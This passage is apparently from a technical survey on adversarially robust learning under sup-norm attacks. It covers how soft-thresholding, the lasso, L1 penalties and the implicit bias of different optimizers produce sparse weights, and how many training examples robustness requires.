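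A learner can choose this threshold without knowing that θ is sparse, because 0.5 is also ε, and soft-thresholding by ε is the optimal rule for any mean, sparse or dense. Applied to the sample mean at n = 100, soft-thresholding zeroes the same noise. It also shrinks the useful weights to about 0.5 instead of 1 but leaves the noise in them unchanged, so the robust error is slightly higher, about 4.7 in 10 million. A learner who knows only ε therefore gets nearly all of the benefit.

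Such a learner doesn't have to choose the threshold. Dobriban and colleagues study adversarial training with a linear loss, which chooses weights with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 to minimize the average of −y⟨w, x⟩ + ε‖w‖₁. The attack acts as an L1 penalty on the weights, and they show that the solution is the soft-thresholded sample mean, scaled to length 1.

The next table gives the number of examples needed for 1% error in this problem, using typical values for the random quantities.

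| Learner | Standard error of 1% | Robust error of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 6 | about 21,900 |
| Soft-thresholded by 0.5 | 4 | 20 |
| Soft-thresholded by 0.9 | about 3 | about 10 |

Robustness multiplies the number of examples needed by more than 3,000 for the sample mean, but only by three to five for the thresholded learners. The third row shows what a learner can gain by knowing about the sparsity. With so few examples, many noise entries exceed 0.5, and a higher threshold removes more of them but also shrinks the useful weights. The higher threshold halves the number of examples needed, a small saving compared with the thousandfold reduction from thresholding by ε.

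### Back to the √d regime

The example has ‖θ‖₂ = 10, whereas Schmidt and colleagues' theorems assume ‖θ‖₂ = √d. The error formula is more useful than the theorems' explicit constants for checking whether thresholding also removes the growth in their setting, because the constants are too loose to give a numerical answer. At ε = ¼ and σ = d^(1/4)/32, the noise level they use to prove the upper bound, the lower bound doesn't reach one example until d is above 10¹³.

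The comparison uses ε = ¼ and σ = 0.65·d^(1/4). At this noise level, the rule w = yx, learned from one example, has a standard classification error of about 1%. The dense mean has independent standard Gaussian entries. The sparse mean has √d nonzero entries of size d^(1/4), so its length is √d, about the same as the dense mean's. The table shows the number of examples needed for a robust error of 1%.

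| Mean | Learner | d = 10⁴ | d = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Sample mean | 6 | about 200 |
| Dense | Best possible | 5 | about 70 |
| Sparse | Sample mean | 6 | about 200 |
| Sparse | Soft-thresholded sample mean | 2 | 2 |

The rule in the second row is optimal. Given the training data, a new example comes from a Gaussian mixture centred on the shrunken sample mean, so the best rule soft-thresholds that vector by ε. Even this rule needs many more examples in the larger dimension, as Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound implies. With plenty of data, most of its weights are nonzero, because only about 20% of standard Gaussian entries are smaller than ¼ in absolute value.

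For the sparse mean, the sample mean does no better than before, because nearly all of its L1 norm still comes from noise. Soft-thresholding at three times the noise level, 3σ/√n, reduces the requirement to two examples in both dimensions. At still larger d the requirement would grow, but only logarithmically, because the threshold must rise with the largest of the d noise entries, which grows as √(2·ln d).

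In this comparison ε is much smaller than the noise in the sample mean, so thresholding by ε would leave most of the noise. The learner needs a higher threshold, and choosing one relies on the assumption that the mean is sparse. Once ε exceeds about σ·√(2·ln d / n), soft-thresholding by ε removes the noise without that assumption. In the earlier example, this happens at about 74 examples.

### Is there a proved rate for sparse means?

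A short literature search found no published minimax rate for robust classification with a sparse mean, though one may exist. The closest result is in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020), which proves lower bounds on the estimation error for robust regression rather than classification. The bound is much smaller for sparse models than for dense ones. According to a remark in the same paper, the earlier minimax bound for robust classification covered only the dense case. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Javanmard and Mehrabi on Gaussian mixtures with low-dimensional latent structure, but that result concerns the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy.

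Dan and colleagues' proofs nevertheless supply much of what is needed to prove a sparse rate when the noise is equal, independent and of known size. Their lower-bound argument works almost unchanged for sparse means. For any sparse mean θ′, increasing the size of each nonzero entry by ε gives a new mean that is just as sparse, and soft-thresholding the new mean by ε gives back θ′. Under attack, any classifier's excess risk for the new mean is at least its ordinary excess risk for θ′, so learning a sparse mean robustly is at least as hard as learning one ordinarily at the same r.

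In the other direction, their upper-bound proof contains an inequality that holds for any estimate θ̂ of the mean, not only the sample mean. If w = η_ε(θ̂) is nonzero, then

‖η_ε(θ)‖₂ − (⟨w, θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ‖₂² / (2‖w‖₂)

The left side is how far the learned rule falls short of the best one, before dividing by σ. Estimating θ accurately in Euclidean distance is therefore enough for robustness. The sample mean has an expected squared error of σ²d/n, which produces the factor d/n in the excess risk. When θ has s nonzero entries, soft-thresholding the sample mean by λ = σ·√(2·ln d / n) reduces this error to at most σ²(2·ln d + 1)(s + 1)/n, by a standard bound. The factor d/n then becomes s·log(d)/n.

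Soft-thresholding by λ and then by ε is the same as soft-thresholding once by λ + ε. A learner who expects a sparse mean should therefore add an allowance for noise to the attack size, as the threshold of 0.9 did in the example. There, the guaranteed squared error falls from 10,000/n to about 1,960/n, a factor of five. The actual reduction was far larger, partly because the inequality compares the learner with the best possible rule, while the table's target is only 1% error.

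### What the mean has to look like

Thresholding helps only if the useful entries are larger than ε. If the 100 useful entries were 0.4 instead of 1, an attack of size 0.5 could cancel all of them, and no classifier would beat chance with any amount of data. If they were 0.6, the signal left after the attack would have length 1, and the best robust error would be 16%.

The useful entries must also be larger than the noise in the estimate. The largest of the 9,900 noise entries is about σ·√(2·ln d / n), so a threshold that removes nearly all of them must lie between that level and the useful entries. The number of examples needed is proportional to σ²·ln d, so doubling σ quadruples it.

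The mean also has to be sparse in the coordinates that the attacker changes. A signal that is sparse in some other representation, such as the frequencies of an image, doesn't qualify if the attacker changes pixels. For example, rotating the axes can turn the mean with 100 ones into a flat one with 10,000 entries of 0.1. The length is still 10 and ordinary classification is exactly as hard, but an attacker who can change each new coordinate by 0.5 removes the signal completely. The flat mean has the same best robust error as the sparse one only if ε is reduced to 0.05. Even against this much weaker attack, the sample mean takes about 70 examples to reach 1% robust error. Soft-thresholding it by ε lowers that only to just over 60, because every coordinate is useful and a threshold can remove little noise without also removing signal.

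Only η_ε(θ) has to be sparse, so any number of entries of θ may be nonzero as long as most are below ε. Suppose the other 9,900 entries in the example were 0.4. They would add a lot of signal for ordinary classification, but with ε = 0.5 the best robust rule would still ignore them, and its error would still be Φ(−5). Learning to ignore them would take more data than if they were zero, however, because estimates centred on 0.4 often land above 0.5 by chance. At n = 100, soft-thresholding the sample mean by ε would give a robust error of about 0.2%, compared with 5 in 10 million when those entries are zero.

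## Does adversarial training already produce sparse weights?

For Gaussian mixtures, adversarial training with a linear loss soft-thresholds the sample mean by ε, which sets many weights to zero without a separate penalty. Other losses have a similar effect because a sup-norm attack on a linear model always puts ε‖w‖₁ into the loss. Whether a learner needs more sparsity depends mainly on how ε compares with the noise in the training data. If ε is too small, adversarial training can fit the noise exactly, and an added L1 penalty may help.

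### A penalty inside each example's loss

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the case of logistic regression. Let mᵢ = yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ be the signed score of example i after the worst attack. Adversarial training minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−mᵢ))

while training with a separate L1 penalty minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩)) + λ‖w‖₁

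The separate penalty adds λ to the loss per unit of L1 norm, however well the model fits. Under adversarial training, the rate for example i is ε·pᵢ, where pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(mᵢ)) and mᵢ is the example's score after the attack. With ε = 0.1, the rate is 0.05 for a score of 0 but only 0.0007 for a score of 5. It shrinks only if the model can reach large scores. If the model can't, adversarial training makes the underfitting worse, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes adversarial training of linear models geometrically as shifting the data relative to the loss, and weight decay as rescaling the loss.

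One might expect the sparsity to fade along with the charge, but it doesn't. Setting the derivative of the adversarial loss to zero shows that the best wⱼ is zero whenever

| Σᵢ pᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ | / Σᵢ pᵢ < ε

The left side is a weighted average of coordinate j's signal, yᵢxᵢⱼ, in which the worst-fitted examples count most. As the fit improves, the pull of the data and the charge on the weights shrink together, so the threshold stays at ε. With a separate penalty only the pull of the data shrinks, so a fixed λ becomes harsher in relative terms. (If some w classifies every training example correctly under attack, scaling it up always lowers the loss. There is then no minimizer, and the weights depend on the training algorithm.)

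Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the two methods on MNIST with a maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25. An L1 penalty on the first layer with λ = 0.0025 left the training error above 5%, and smaller values of λ allowed training to succeed but didn't improve generalization. Although this ε is a hundred times larger than this λ, in a linear model the two penalize the weights equally once the average pᵢ has fallen to 0.01.

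### Linear regression and the lasso

Most of the theory concerns linear regression, where y is a number and the model predicts ⟨w, x⟩. A sup-norm attacker can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction and does the most harm by pushing it away from y. The worst squared error is therefore (|y − ⟨w, x⟩| + ε‖w‖₁)². Writing rᵢ for the residual yᵢ − ⟨w, xᵢ⟩, the average over the training data expands to

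(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖₁ · (1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ| + ε²‖w‖₁²

The lasso, the standard method for sparse regression, minimizes (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + λ‖w‖₁. The adversarial training loss, apart from its last term, which is small when ε is small, looks like the lasso objective with λ equal to 2ε times the average absolute residual. With ε = 0.1, this λ is 0.2 when the absolute residuals average 1, and 0.02 when they average 0.1.

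The square-root lasso is even closer to the adversarial loss. It minimizes √((1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ²) + λ‖w‖₁, and squaring this doesn't change which w is best. With λ = ε, the square has the same three terms as the adversarial loss, except that the root-mean-square residual replaces the average absolute residual. These two quantities differ by only about 20% for Gaussian residuals.

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, traced this difference to how the attacker is limited. The square-root lasso corresponds to an attacker whose changes to each input variable have a limited Euclidean norm across all examples, so the changes can be concentrated on a few examples. The sup-norm attacker can change each variable by at most ε in any example. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, sup-norm adversarial training gave sparse solutions,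 and its coefficients followed nearly the same paths as the lasso's as the strength of the attack or penalty varied. Training against Euclidean attacks behaved more like ridge regression, which penalizes the squared L2 norm, though its coefficients all dropped to zero at about ε = 0.3.

Adversarial training can match the lasso exactly. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, assume centred inputs and positive outputs. When the weights w are small enough that no prediction exceeds the corresponding output, the average absolute residual equals the average output. This doesn't depend on w, so every adversarial solution in this range is also a lasso solution for some λ.

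### How large the attack has to be

Suppose the outputs follow yᵢ = ⟨w\*, xᵢ⟩ + ξᵢ, where ξᵢ is noise. The in-sample prediction error of a learned vector ŵ is (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨ŵ − w\*, xᵢ⟩², which compares its predictions with the noiseless ones on the training inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if

ε > 3 · maxⱼ | Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢⱼ | / Σᵢ |ξᵢ|

then this error is at most

8ε‖w\*‖₁ · ( (1/n) Σᵢ |ξᵢ| + 10ε‖w\*‖₁ )

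The condition requires ε to be at least three times the largest signal that noise alone produces in any coordinate. The formula for this signal is a ratio, and doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the learner can choose ε without knowing the noise level. The lasso's λ, by contrast, has to be proportional to the noise level, which is hard to estimate because the noise isn't observed directly, as *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) notes. The square-root lasso avoids this difficulty in the same way as adversarial training. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rule by predicting a wheat trait from genetic markers. They set the scale of ε by putting randomly generated noise into the formula, and the result was about as good as that of a lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation.

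For Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, an ε of order √(log d/n) is enough, and the error then falls as √(log d/n). The bound depends on w\* only through its L1 norm and doesn't assume that any entries of w\* are zero.

The required ε can be large in practice. For 1,000 examples with 10,000 coordinates of typical size 1, the condition requires an ε of about 0.53, or half the size of a typical input value. In these theorems the learner reduces ε as data accumulate, whereas in robust learning the attacker determines it. For inputs with 3,072 coordinates of typical size 0.5, roughly like CIFAR-10 images, and the usual ε = 8/255, the condition holds only with at least about 63,000 examples, or about 7,000 without the factor of 3 from the proof. With fewer examples, noise can produce signals larger than ε, and the attack's L1 term is too weak to remove them.

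### When the model can fit the training data exactly

If there are more coordinates than examples, many weight vectors usually fit every output exactly, including the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training produces the one among these with the smallest L1 norm whenever ε is at most a threshold ε̄. The lasso approaches such a solution only as λ goes to zero.

One example with x = 1 and y = 1 shows why. The adversarial loss is the square of |1 − w| + ε|w|. For ε below 1 the minimum is at exactly w = 1, and for ε above 1 it jumps to w = 0. The lasso's minimum is at w = 1 − λ/2 for λ up to 2, so it moves gradually. In general

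ε̄ = 1 / (n · maxᵢ |αᵢ|)

where α maximizes Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ subject to |Σᵢ αᵢxᵢⱼ| ≤ 1 for every coordinate j. Below the threshold, changing ε has no effect on the solution.

There is always a smallest-L1 exact fit with at most n nonzero weights, which is very sparse when d is much larger than n. This sparsity doesn't prevent overfitting, because the fit also reproduces the noise, so its in-sample prediction error equals the average squared noise. In the wheat data with 1,000 markers, the tuned lasso and tuned adversarial training clearly beat the exact fit, but the three methods performed about equally with many more markers.

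### A faster rate when the true rule is sparse

If w\* has only s nonzero entries, the error can fall faster than √(log d/n). In *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, Xie and Huo (2024) prove that sup-norm adversarial training with ε of order √(log d/n) has an in-sample prediction error of order s·log(d)/n. No method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor over all s-sparse rules. At this rate, halving the error takes about twice as many examples, rather than four times as many.

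The proof needs the restricted eigenvalue condition on the data matrix X, whose rows are the inputs. When d exceeds n, some nonzero vectors v satisfy Xv = 0, so the training data can't distinguish w from w + v. The condition rules this out for vectors concentrated on a few coordinates. It requires a constant γ > 0 such that

‖Xv‖₂ ≥ γ√n · ‖v‖₂

for every v that has at most three times as much L1 norm outside some set of s coordinates as inside it. Two identical input variables violate the condition, because adding 1 to one weight and subtracting 1 from the other leaves every prediction unchanged. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, so for images γ may be very small, and the error bound contains a factor of 1/γ².

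The constants in Xie and Huo's corollary are also large. For s = 10, d = 10,000 and uncorrelated inputs of typical size 1, the bound stays above the error of always predicting zero until n reaches about 5.8 million. The result is useful for its rate, but not for estimating how many examples a learner needs.

A small prediction error doesn't imply that any weights are exactly zero. Xie and Huo (2024) study exact zeros for a wider class of models in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*. They show that, with the right scaling of ε, adversarial training gives an irrelevant coordinate exactly zero weight with positive probability in the limit. This is weaker than finding the right support, so they propose a two-step version, adaptive adversarial training, which finds it with probability approaching one. *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation*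 (2026) proves a similar result about zeros for estimates of inverse covariance matrices, with ε of order 1/√n.

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) treats adversarial training and the square-root lasso as two ends of one family. The attacker perturbs each example i by an amount tᵢ, subject to a limit on the Lp norm of the vector t, for some p between 2 and ∞. Setting p = ∞ gives every example the same limit, as in adversarial training, and p = 2 gives the square-root lasso. The whole family has the 1/√n rate in general and the 1/n rate under sparsity and the restricted eigenvalue condition, again without knowledge of the noise level. However, the 1/n bound grows as s², so it is looser than Xie and Huo's bound for adversarial training. In simulations, the error fell at the predicted rates for p = 2,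 3, 6 and ∞. Adversarial training therefore seems to have no particular advantage over the square-root lasso for ordinary prediction.

### Ordinary error is not robust error

The rates so far are all for ordinary error on the training inputs. As with the sample mean in Gaussian mixtures, small errors in the weights on many irrelevant coordinates can add a lot to the L1 norm while leaving the ordinary error low. A robust guarantee therefore also has to control the L1 norm of the error in the weights. The target also differs, because the weights with the lowest robust error at a fixed ε generally aren't w\*.

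Ribeiro and colleagues do have one result on robust error, for the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. They bound the difference between the square roots of its robust and ordinary squared errors, using the training loss at ε̄ and the ratio of the test attack to ε̄. Because the residuals are zero, the bound simplifies to ε‖w‖₁, where ε is the size of the test attack. The same inequality holds for any linear model. The bound shows why a small L1 norm is desirable but doesn't establish how many examples are needed to learn a model with both a small L1 norm and low error.

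*Robust Linear Regression* (2023) bounds the robust error itself, for attacks in any norm, but uses a two-stage method instead of adversarial training. It first estimates w\* and the covariance of the inputs, then computes robust weights from these estimates. The robust error of these weights is at most about 1.11 times the lowest possible, plus a term for estimation error. If w\* is sparse, the square-root lasso reduces the part of that term that comes from estimating w\* to order s·log(d/s)/n. The part that comes from estimating the covariance is of order d/n without further assumptions, so a sparse w\* doesn't remove the dependence on dimension unless the covariance is known or has a simple structure. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* also uses sparsity in the first stage, so both methods save data through a sparse estimate made before they account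 for any attack.

In *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) add an L1 penalty to adversarial training. They consider Gaussian inputs with d growing much faster than n. Without the penalty, gradient descent drives the adversarial training loss towards zero, while the robust test loss approaches that of always predicting zero. A simulation with 20 examples and 1,000 coordinates, ten of which mattered, showed the same pattern. If w\* is sparse and the inputs are independent, an L1 penalty of suitable strength makes the robust error approach its lowest possible value.

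That theorem is for Euclidean attacks, which put ε‖w‖₂ into the loss, so the L1 term comes only from the penalty. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether sup-norm training needs the extra penalty. But Xing and colleagues show that sup-norm training has the same overfitting problem when ε is at most of order 1/√d.

| Result | Attack | Error it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, √(log d/n) | Sup-norm | Ordinary, on training inputs |
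| Xie and Huo, s·log(d)/n | Sup-norm | Ordinary, on training inputs |
| Stefansson and colleagues, 1/√n and 1/n | Sup-norm with shared budgets | Ordinary, on training inputs |
| *Robust Linear Regression*, two-stage method | Any norm | Robust |
| Xing and colleagues, added L1 penalty | Euclidean | Robust |

### Adding an L1 penalty to sup-norm training

The evidence on sup-norm attacks comes from experiments with neural networks. Xing and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units to tell MNIST zeros from ones, using few enough images that d was large compared with n. They ran 2,000 passes over the data and repeated each experiment 30 times. In the main version, which used Euclidean attacks of size 3, training accuracy reached 100% on both clean and attacked images, with or without the penalty, but robust test accuracy was significantly higher with a penalty of λ =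 0.001. The penalty gave a similar improvement under sup-norm attacks of size 0.3.

They also trained a much larger network, WideResNet34-10, on the full CIFAR-10 training set with λ = 0.00001.

| Attack | L1 penalty | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sup-norm, 8/255 | No | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| Sup-norm, 8/255 | Yes | 84.8% | 54.3% |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | No | 84.3% | 61.8% |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | Yes | 86.6% | 63.1% |

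The L1 penalty added 3.9 points of robust accuracy under sup-norm attacks and 1.3 under Euclidean attacks. If sup-norm training already supplied all the useful L1 regularization, the penalty should have helped less under sup-norm attacks than under Euclidean ones. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the attack and the penalty overlap but argue that they serve different purposes, so it makes sense to use both.

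The gain of 3.9 points is much larger than the variation between runs (standard deviation below 0.4 points), but it's less clear that sparsity caused it. Xing and colleagues didn't report how many weights ended up near zero or compare the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty of similar strength. Any regularizer that slows the late decline in robust test accuracy might have a similar effect. Xing and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the experiment doesn't measure how many fewer training examples are needed with the penalty.

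### Sparse input gradients in neural networks

For a linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is w. A neural network's gradient varies from one input to the next, and researchers often display it as a saliency map, an image showing which pixels most affect the output. These maps tend to look sparser after adversarial training. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cause is again the duality between L∞ and L1. A small sup-norm attack changes the output by about ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient, so training against it favours gradients with a small L1 norm.

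Their theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, trained with a close variant of adversarial training. The number of examples and the width of the network go to infinity while ε and the weight decay shrink at matched rates, so the theorem doesn't cover a fixed ε. In this limit, the trained classifier converges to one that, among the classifiers with the lowest ordinary risk, minimizes the average L1 norm of the input gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity.

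The experiments go further. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, deep networks trained against stronger sup-norm attacks had sparser input gradients. To measure this, Lunk and colleagues used the Hoyer sparsity of the gradient g,

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

which is 0 for a flat vector and 1 for a vector with one nonzero entry. On CIFAR-10, changing the weight decay had little effect on it. Training against Euclidean attacks reduced the L1 norm of the gradients but didn't make them sparser, and the Hoyer sparsity even fell slightly as the attack grew. This supports the explanation by duality, since a general preference for small gradients would probably have shown up under both attacks.

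Adversarial training had a modest effect in the one case with published Hoyer values for a network of the kind the theorem covers. In networks with one hidden layer trained to tell frogs from ships, the gradients had a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, and 0.20 after adversarial training. A vector of 3,072 independent Gaussian draws has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21, so even after adversarial training the gradients were about as evenly spread as random noise. In the ImageNet networks, adversarial training moved many gradient entries close to zero, but very few were exactly zero.

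Even a perfectly sparse input gradient wouldn't imply sparse weights. In a linear network with 784 inputs, 784 hidden units and one output, the first layer can rotate the input so that every hidden unit depends on every pixel, and the output layer can combine the hidden units to recover a single pixel. The gradient then has one nonzero entry, but all 615,440 weights can be nonzero. Conversely, if each hidden unit reads a different pixel and the output adds them up, the gradient is nonzero at every pixel, but only 1,568 of the weights are nonzero, or about 0.25%.

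There is less evidence about the weights themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training made the first-layer weights of their MNIST network much more localized, meaning that each unit responded mainly to a small part of the image. They showed this in pictures of the weights but didn't count how many were at or near zero.

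## Does the training algorithm find the sparse solution?

Whether training finds the sparse solution depends on the algorithm. When one linear rule classifies every attacked training example correctly, many others usually do too. Scaling up any of them drives the loss to zero, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training approaches. That depends on how the algorithm updates the weights, and its tendency towards particular solutions is called implicit bias. Under a sup-norm attack, gradient descent is biased towards a small L2 norm and coordinate descent towards a small L1 norm. In simulations with little data, this difference changed robust accuracy by more than 20 points. But even choosing the separator with the smallest L1 norm can be a slow way to learn a sparse rule, because that separator still has to fit the hardest training examples.

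### Each algorithm favours its own norm

Steepest descent is a family of algorithms that differ in the norm they use to measure the length of a step. Each step is the change to the weights that lowers the loss fastest among all changes of a given length. The L2 norm gives gradient descent. The L1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope. The L∞ norm gives sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in its downhill direction.

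Tsilivis and colleagues proved a theorem about all of these algorithms for linear classifiers. They assume an exponential loss, infinitely small steps and training data that some linear rule separates under attack. From any starting point, steepest descent in the Lr norm then makes the ratio

minᵢ ( yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ ) / ‖w‖ᵣ

approach its largest possible value γ. Equivalently, the direction of w approaches that of a vector with the smallest Lr norm among those that give every attacked example a score of at least 1. Earlier work had covered gradient descent under attack, and the whole family without an attack.

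The proof compares the algorithm's path with the best separator. From any weights w, moving in that separator's direction raises every attacked score by at least γ per unit of Lr length. The steepest direction lowers the loss at least as fast, so each unit of distance travelled adds at least γ to ln(1/loss). The lowest attacked score is never below ln(1/loss), and the distance travelled is at least the distance between w and its starting point. As w grows without bound, the effect of the starting point vanishes, and the ratio of the lowest attacked score to the Lr length of w tends to γ.

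For a single training example x = (2, 1) with label +1 and ε = 0.5, the attacked score under nonnegative weights is 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂. Among the weight vectors that bring this score to 1, (0.6, 0.2) has the smallest L2 norm and (0.67, 0) has the smallest L1 norm. Gradient descent keeps the weaker second coordinate, which coordinate descent drops.

The attack itself also pushes gradient descent towards sparsity. For a general ε up to 1, its solution in this example points along (2 − ε, 1 − ε), so the second weight shrinks as the attack grows and reaches zero at ε = 1. With more examples, the optimality conditions for the smallest L2 norm give

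wⱼ = sign(uⱼ) · ( |uⱼ| − εA )₊, where u = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ and A = Σᵢ αᵢ

The αᵢ are nonnegative and can be positive only for the hardest examples, those whose attacked score is exactly 1. A coordinate gets zero weight if its αᵢ-weighted average signal over these examples is at most ε. This is the same soft-thresholding as in the logistic case, except that only the hardest examples count.

If the attack is strong enough, the choice of algorithm doesn't matter. Let ε\* be the largest attack size that some linear rule can withstand on the whole training set. At that size, the attacked inputs just touch the boundary of any rule that still separates them, so the margin is zero in every norm and no algorithm can select one such rule over another. In the one-example case, ε\* is 2, and only rules with weights along (1, 0) withstand an attack of that size.

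### Getting a small L1 norm from gradient descent

The bias also depends on how the model is built from its parameters. To show this, Tsilivis and colleagues kept gradient descent but changed the model to a diagonal linear network, which computes

f(x) = ⟨u₊² − u₋², x⟩

where u₊ and u₋ are vectors of d parameters each and the squares apply to each coordinate. It can represent exactly the same functions as an ordinary linear classifier, with w = u₊² − u₋². But the cheapest way to produce a weight wⱼ is to set one of its two parameters to √|wⱼ| and the other to zero, which adds |wⱼ| to the squared L2 norm of the parameters. The smallest L2 norm in the parameters is thus the smallest L1 norm in w.

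The training dynamics also favor sparse weights. In this model, wⱼ changes at a rate proportional to (u₊ⱼ² + u₋ⱼ²) times the slope of the loss, so weights that are already large grow faster. If all the parameters start near zero, the weights on the coordinates with the strongest signal grow while the rest barely change.

The guarantee is weaker than for linear classifiers because the problem is no longer convex in the parameters. If the loss goes to zero, the parameters converge in direction to a stationary point of the L2 problem. Such a point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be the minimum. In the one-example case, w = (0, 2) comes from such a point. Its L1 norm is three times the smallest possible, but both parameters for the first coordinate are zero, so their gradient is zero too. A run that starts with every parameter slightly above zero should avoid that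 point. Tsilivis and colleagues believe that convergence to the true minimum can be proved.

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to steepest descent in any norm for a wide class of nonlinear networks, including ReLU networks without biases. Once the network fits its training data, a smoothed version of the margin in the algorithm's norm never decreases, and any limiting direction of the weights is again that of a stationary point. This result applies only to training without an attack. Earlier work had also found networks in which such points aren't even locally optimal.

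### Simulations in 512 dimensions

Tsilivis and colleagues compared the algorithms on synthetic data labelled by a linear rule w\*, with d = 512 and between 64 and 1,024 training examples. For each training set they estimated ε\* with a long run of coordinate descent, then ran adversarial training with ε set to various fractions of ε\*. They tested each classifier on about 262,000 new inputs at the ε used in training.

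With a dense rule and dense Gaussian inputs, the algorithms generalized about equally well without an attack. At ε = ε\*/4 and with few training examples, gradient descent's robust generalization gap was more than 20 points larger than that of coordinate descent or the diagonal network. With a rule that used about 4 of the 512 coordinates, the two L1-type methods did better than gradient descent even without an attack, and their lead widened under attack.

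The gap between robust training and test accuracy is a more useful measure here than in Yin and colleagues' MNIST experiment. For dense inputs, every method reached 100% robust accuracy on the training data, so any reduction in the gap is an equal gain in robust test accuracy.

Averaged over training set sizes, coordinate descent's lead over gradient descent grew as ε increased from 0 to ε\*/4. The lead must shrink again by ε\*, where the methods reach the same solution. When the rule was dense and the inputs very sparse, gradient descent could still do better under attack, consistent with the bounds for that case.

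The dense case is surprising because the bounds predicted roughly equal performance. One likely reason is that the bounds assume some rule withstands the attack on every input, and no rule does when inputs are Gaussian. A sparser rule can then have a lower robust error than w\*, as in the comparisons with tuned penalties. At ε = ε\*/2 in the dense case, coordinate descent generalized better under attack, but gradient descent generalized better on unchanged inputs.

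These results don't directly show how many samples robustness requires. Each training set had its own ε\*, which tends to fall as examples are added, so larger training sets generally faced weaker attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues also stopped the linear methods at a common training loss of 0.001, so they compared the algorithms at that loss rather than in the limit that the theorem describes.

### Neural networks on MNIST

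For neural networks, Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent. They avoided coordinate descent because it changes one weight at a time, which is slow in large models, and because they had trouble running it at large ε. They first trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases on small random subsets of MNIST to tell twos from sevens. Without an attack, the two algorithms gave similar test accuracy. At ε = 0.2, both reached 100% robust training accuracy, but sign descent's robust test accuracy was 4.11 points higher on average over three runs. Only gradient descent's robust test accuracy declined late in training.

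But gradient descent did better with convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, and its lead was larger with fewer images and stronger attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that changing the architecture can reverse an algorithm's bias, as it did with the diagonal network.

Both experiments support the general claim that the choice of algorithm matters more under attack, but they provide little evidence about sparsity. Sign descent favours a small L∞ norm, which in a linear model means evenly spread weights. That is the worst of the three choices against a sup-norm attack, yet sign descent performed best in the simpler network. Neither experiment measured how sparse the trained weights were or trained a network with coordinate descent. Sign descent is still worth studying because it closely resembles Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers.

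### Gradient descent takes a very long time to get there

The theorem for linear models assumes infinitely small steps. Earlier discrete-time results for gradient descent under attack needed steps that shrink exponentially with √d, which for d = 784 could mean a step of around 10⁻¹². *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) removed this restriction for logistic regression under sup-norm attacks. It proved that gradient descent converges in direction to the robust separator with the smallest L2 norm at any constant step size, so larger steps don't change that direction.

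After t steps, the distance between the current direction and the limit is of order

ln ln t / ln t

and they give a dataset on which this rate is exact. It has two positive examples, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), and ε = ¼. The limit is the sparse direction (1, 0), because the attack can cancel the second coordinate of the first example. If the formula held exactly at finite t, the distance would be 0.28 after a thousand steps, 0.19 after a million and 0.15 after a billion. Gradient descent does find the sparse solution here, but it would take an absurd number of steps to make the second weight negligible.

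Feng and Paudice also found that for any ε below 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, there is a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss increases infinitely often, whereas without an attack it eventually decreases at every step.

The dataset has a single example with one coordinate of 2 and 16T⁴ coordinates of 1/(4T²). The best robust rule ignores the small coordinates. But at w = 0 the attack's L1 term contributes nothing to the gradient, so the first step gives every coordinate some weight. Later steps push the weights on the small coordinates back towards zero and overshoot. These weights are tiny, but their total L1 norm outweighs the progress on the first coordinate. The construction is extreme, with 1.6 billion small coordinates for T = 100, but it shows that gradient descent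 can fail to find a sparse rule even when the attack's L1 penalty favours one.

### Fitting the hardest examples can hurt

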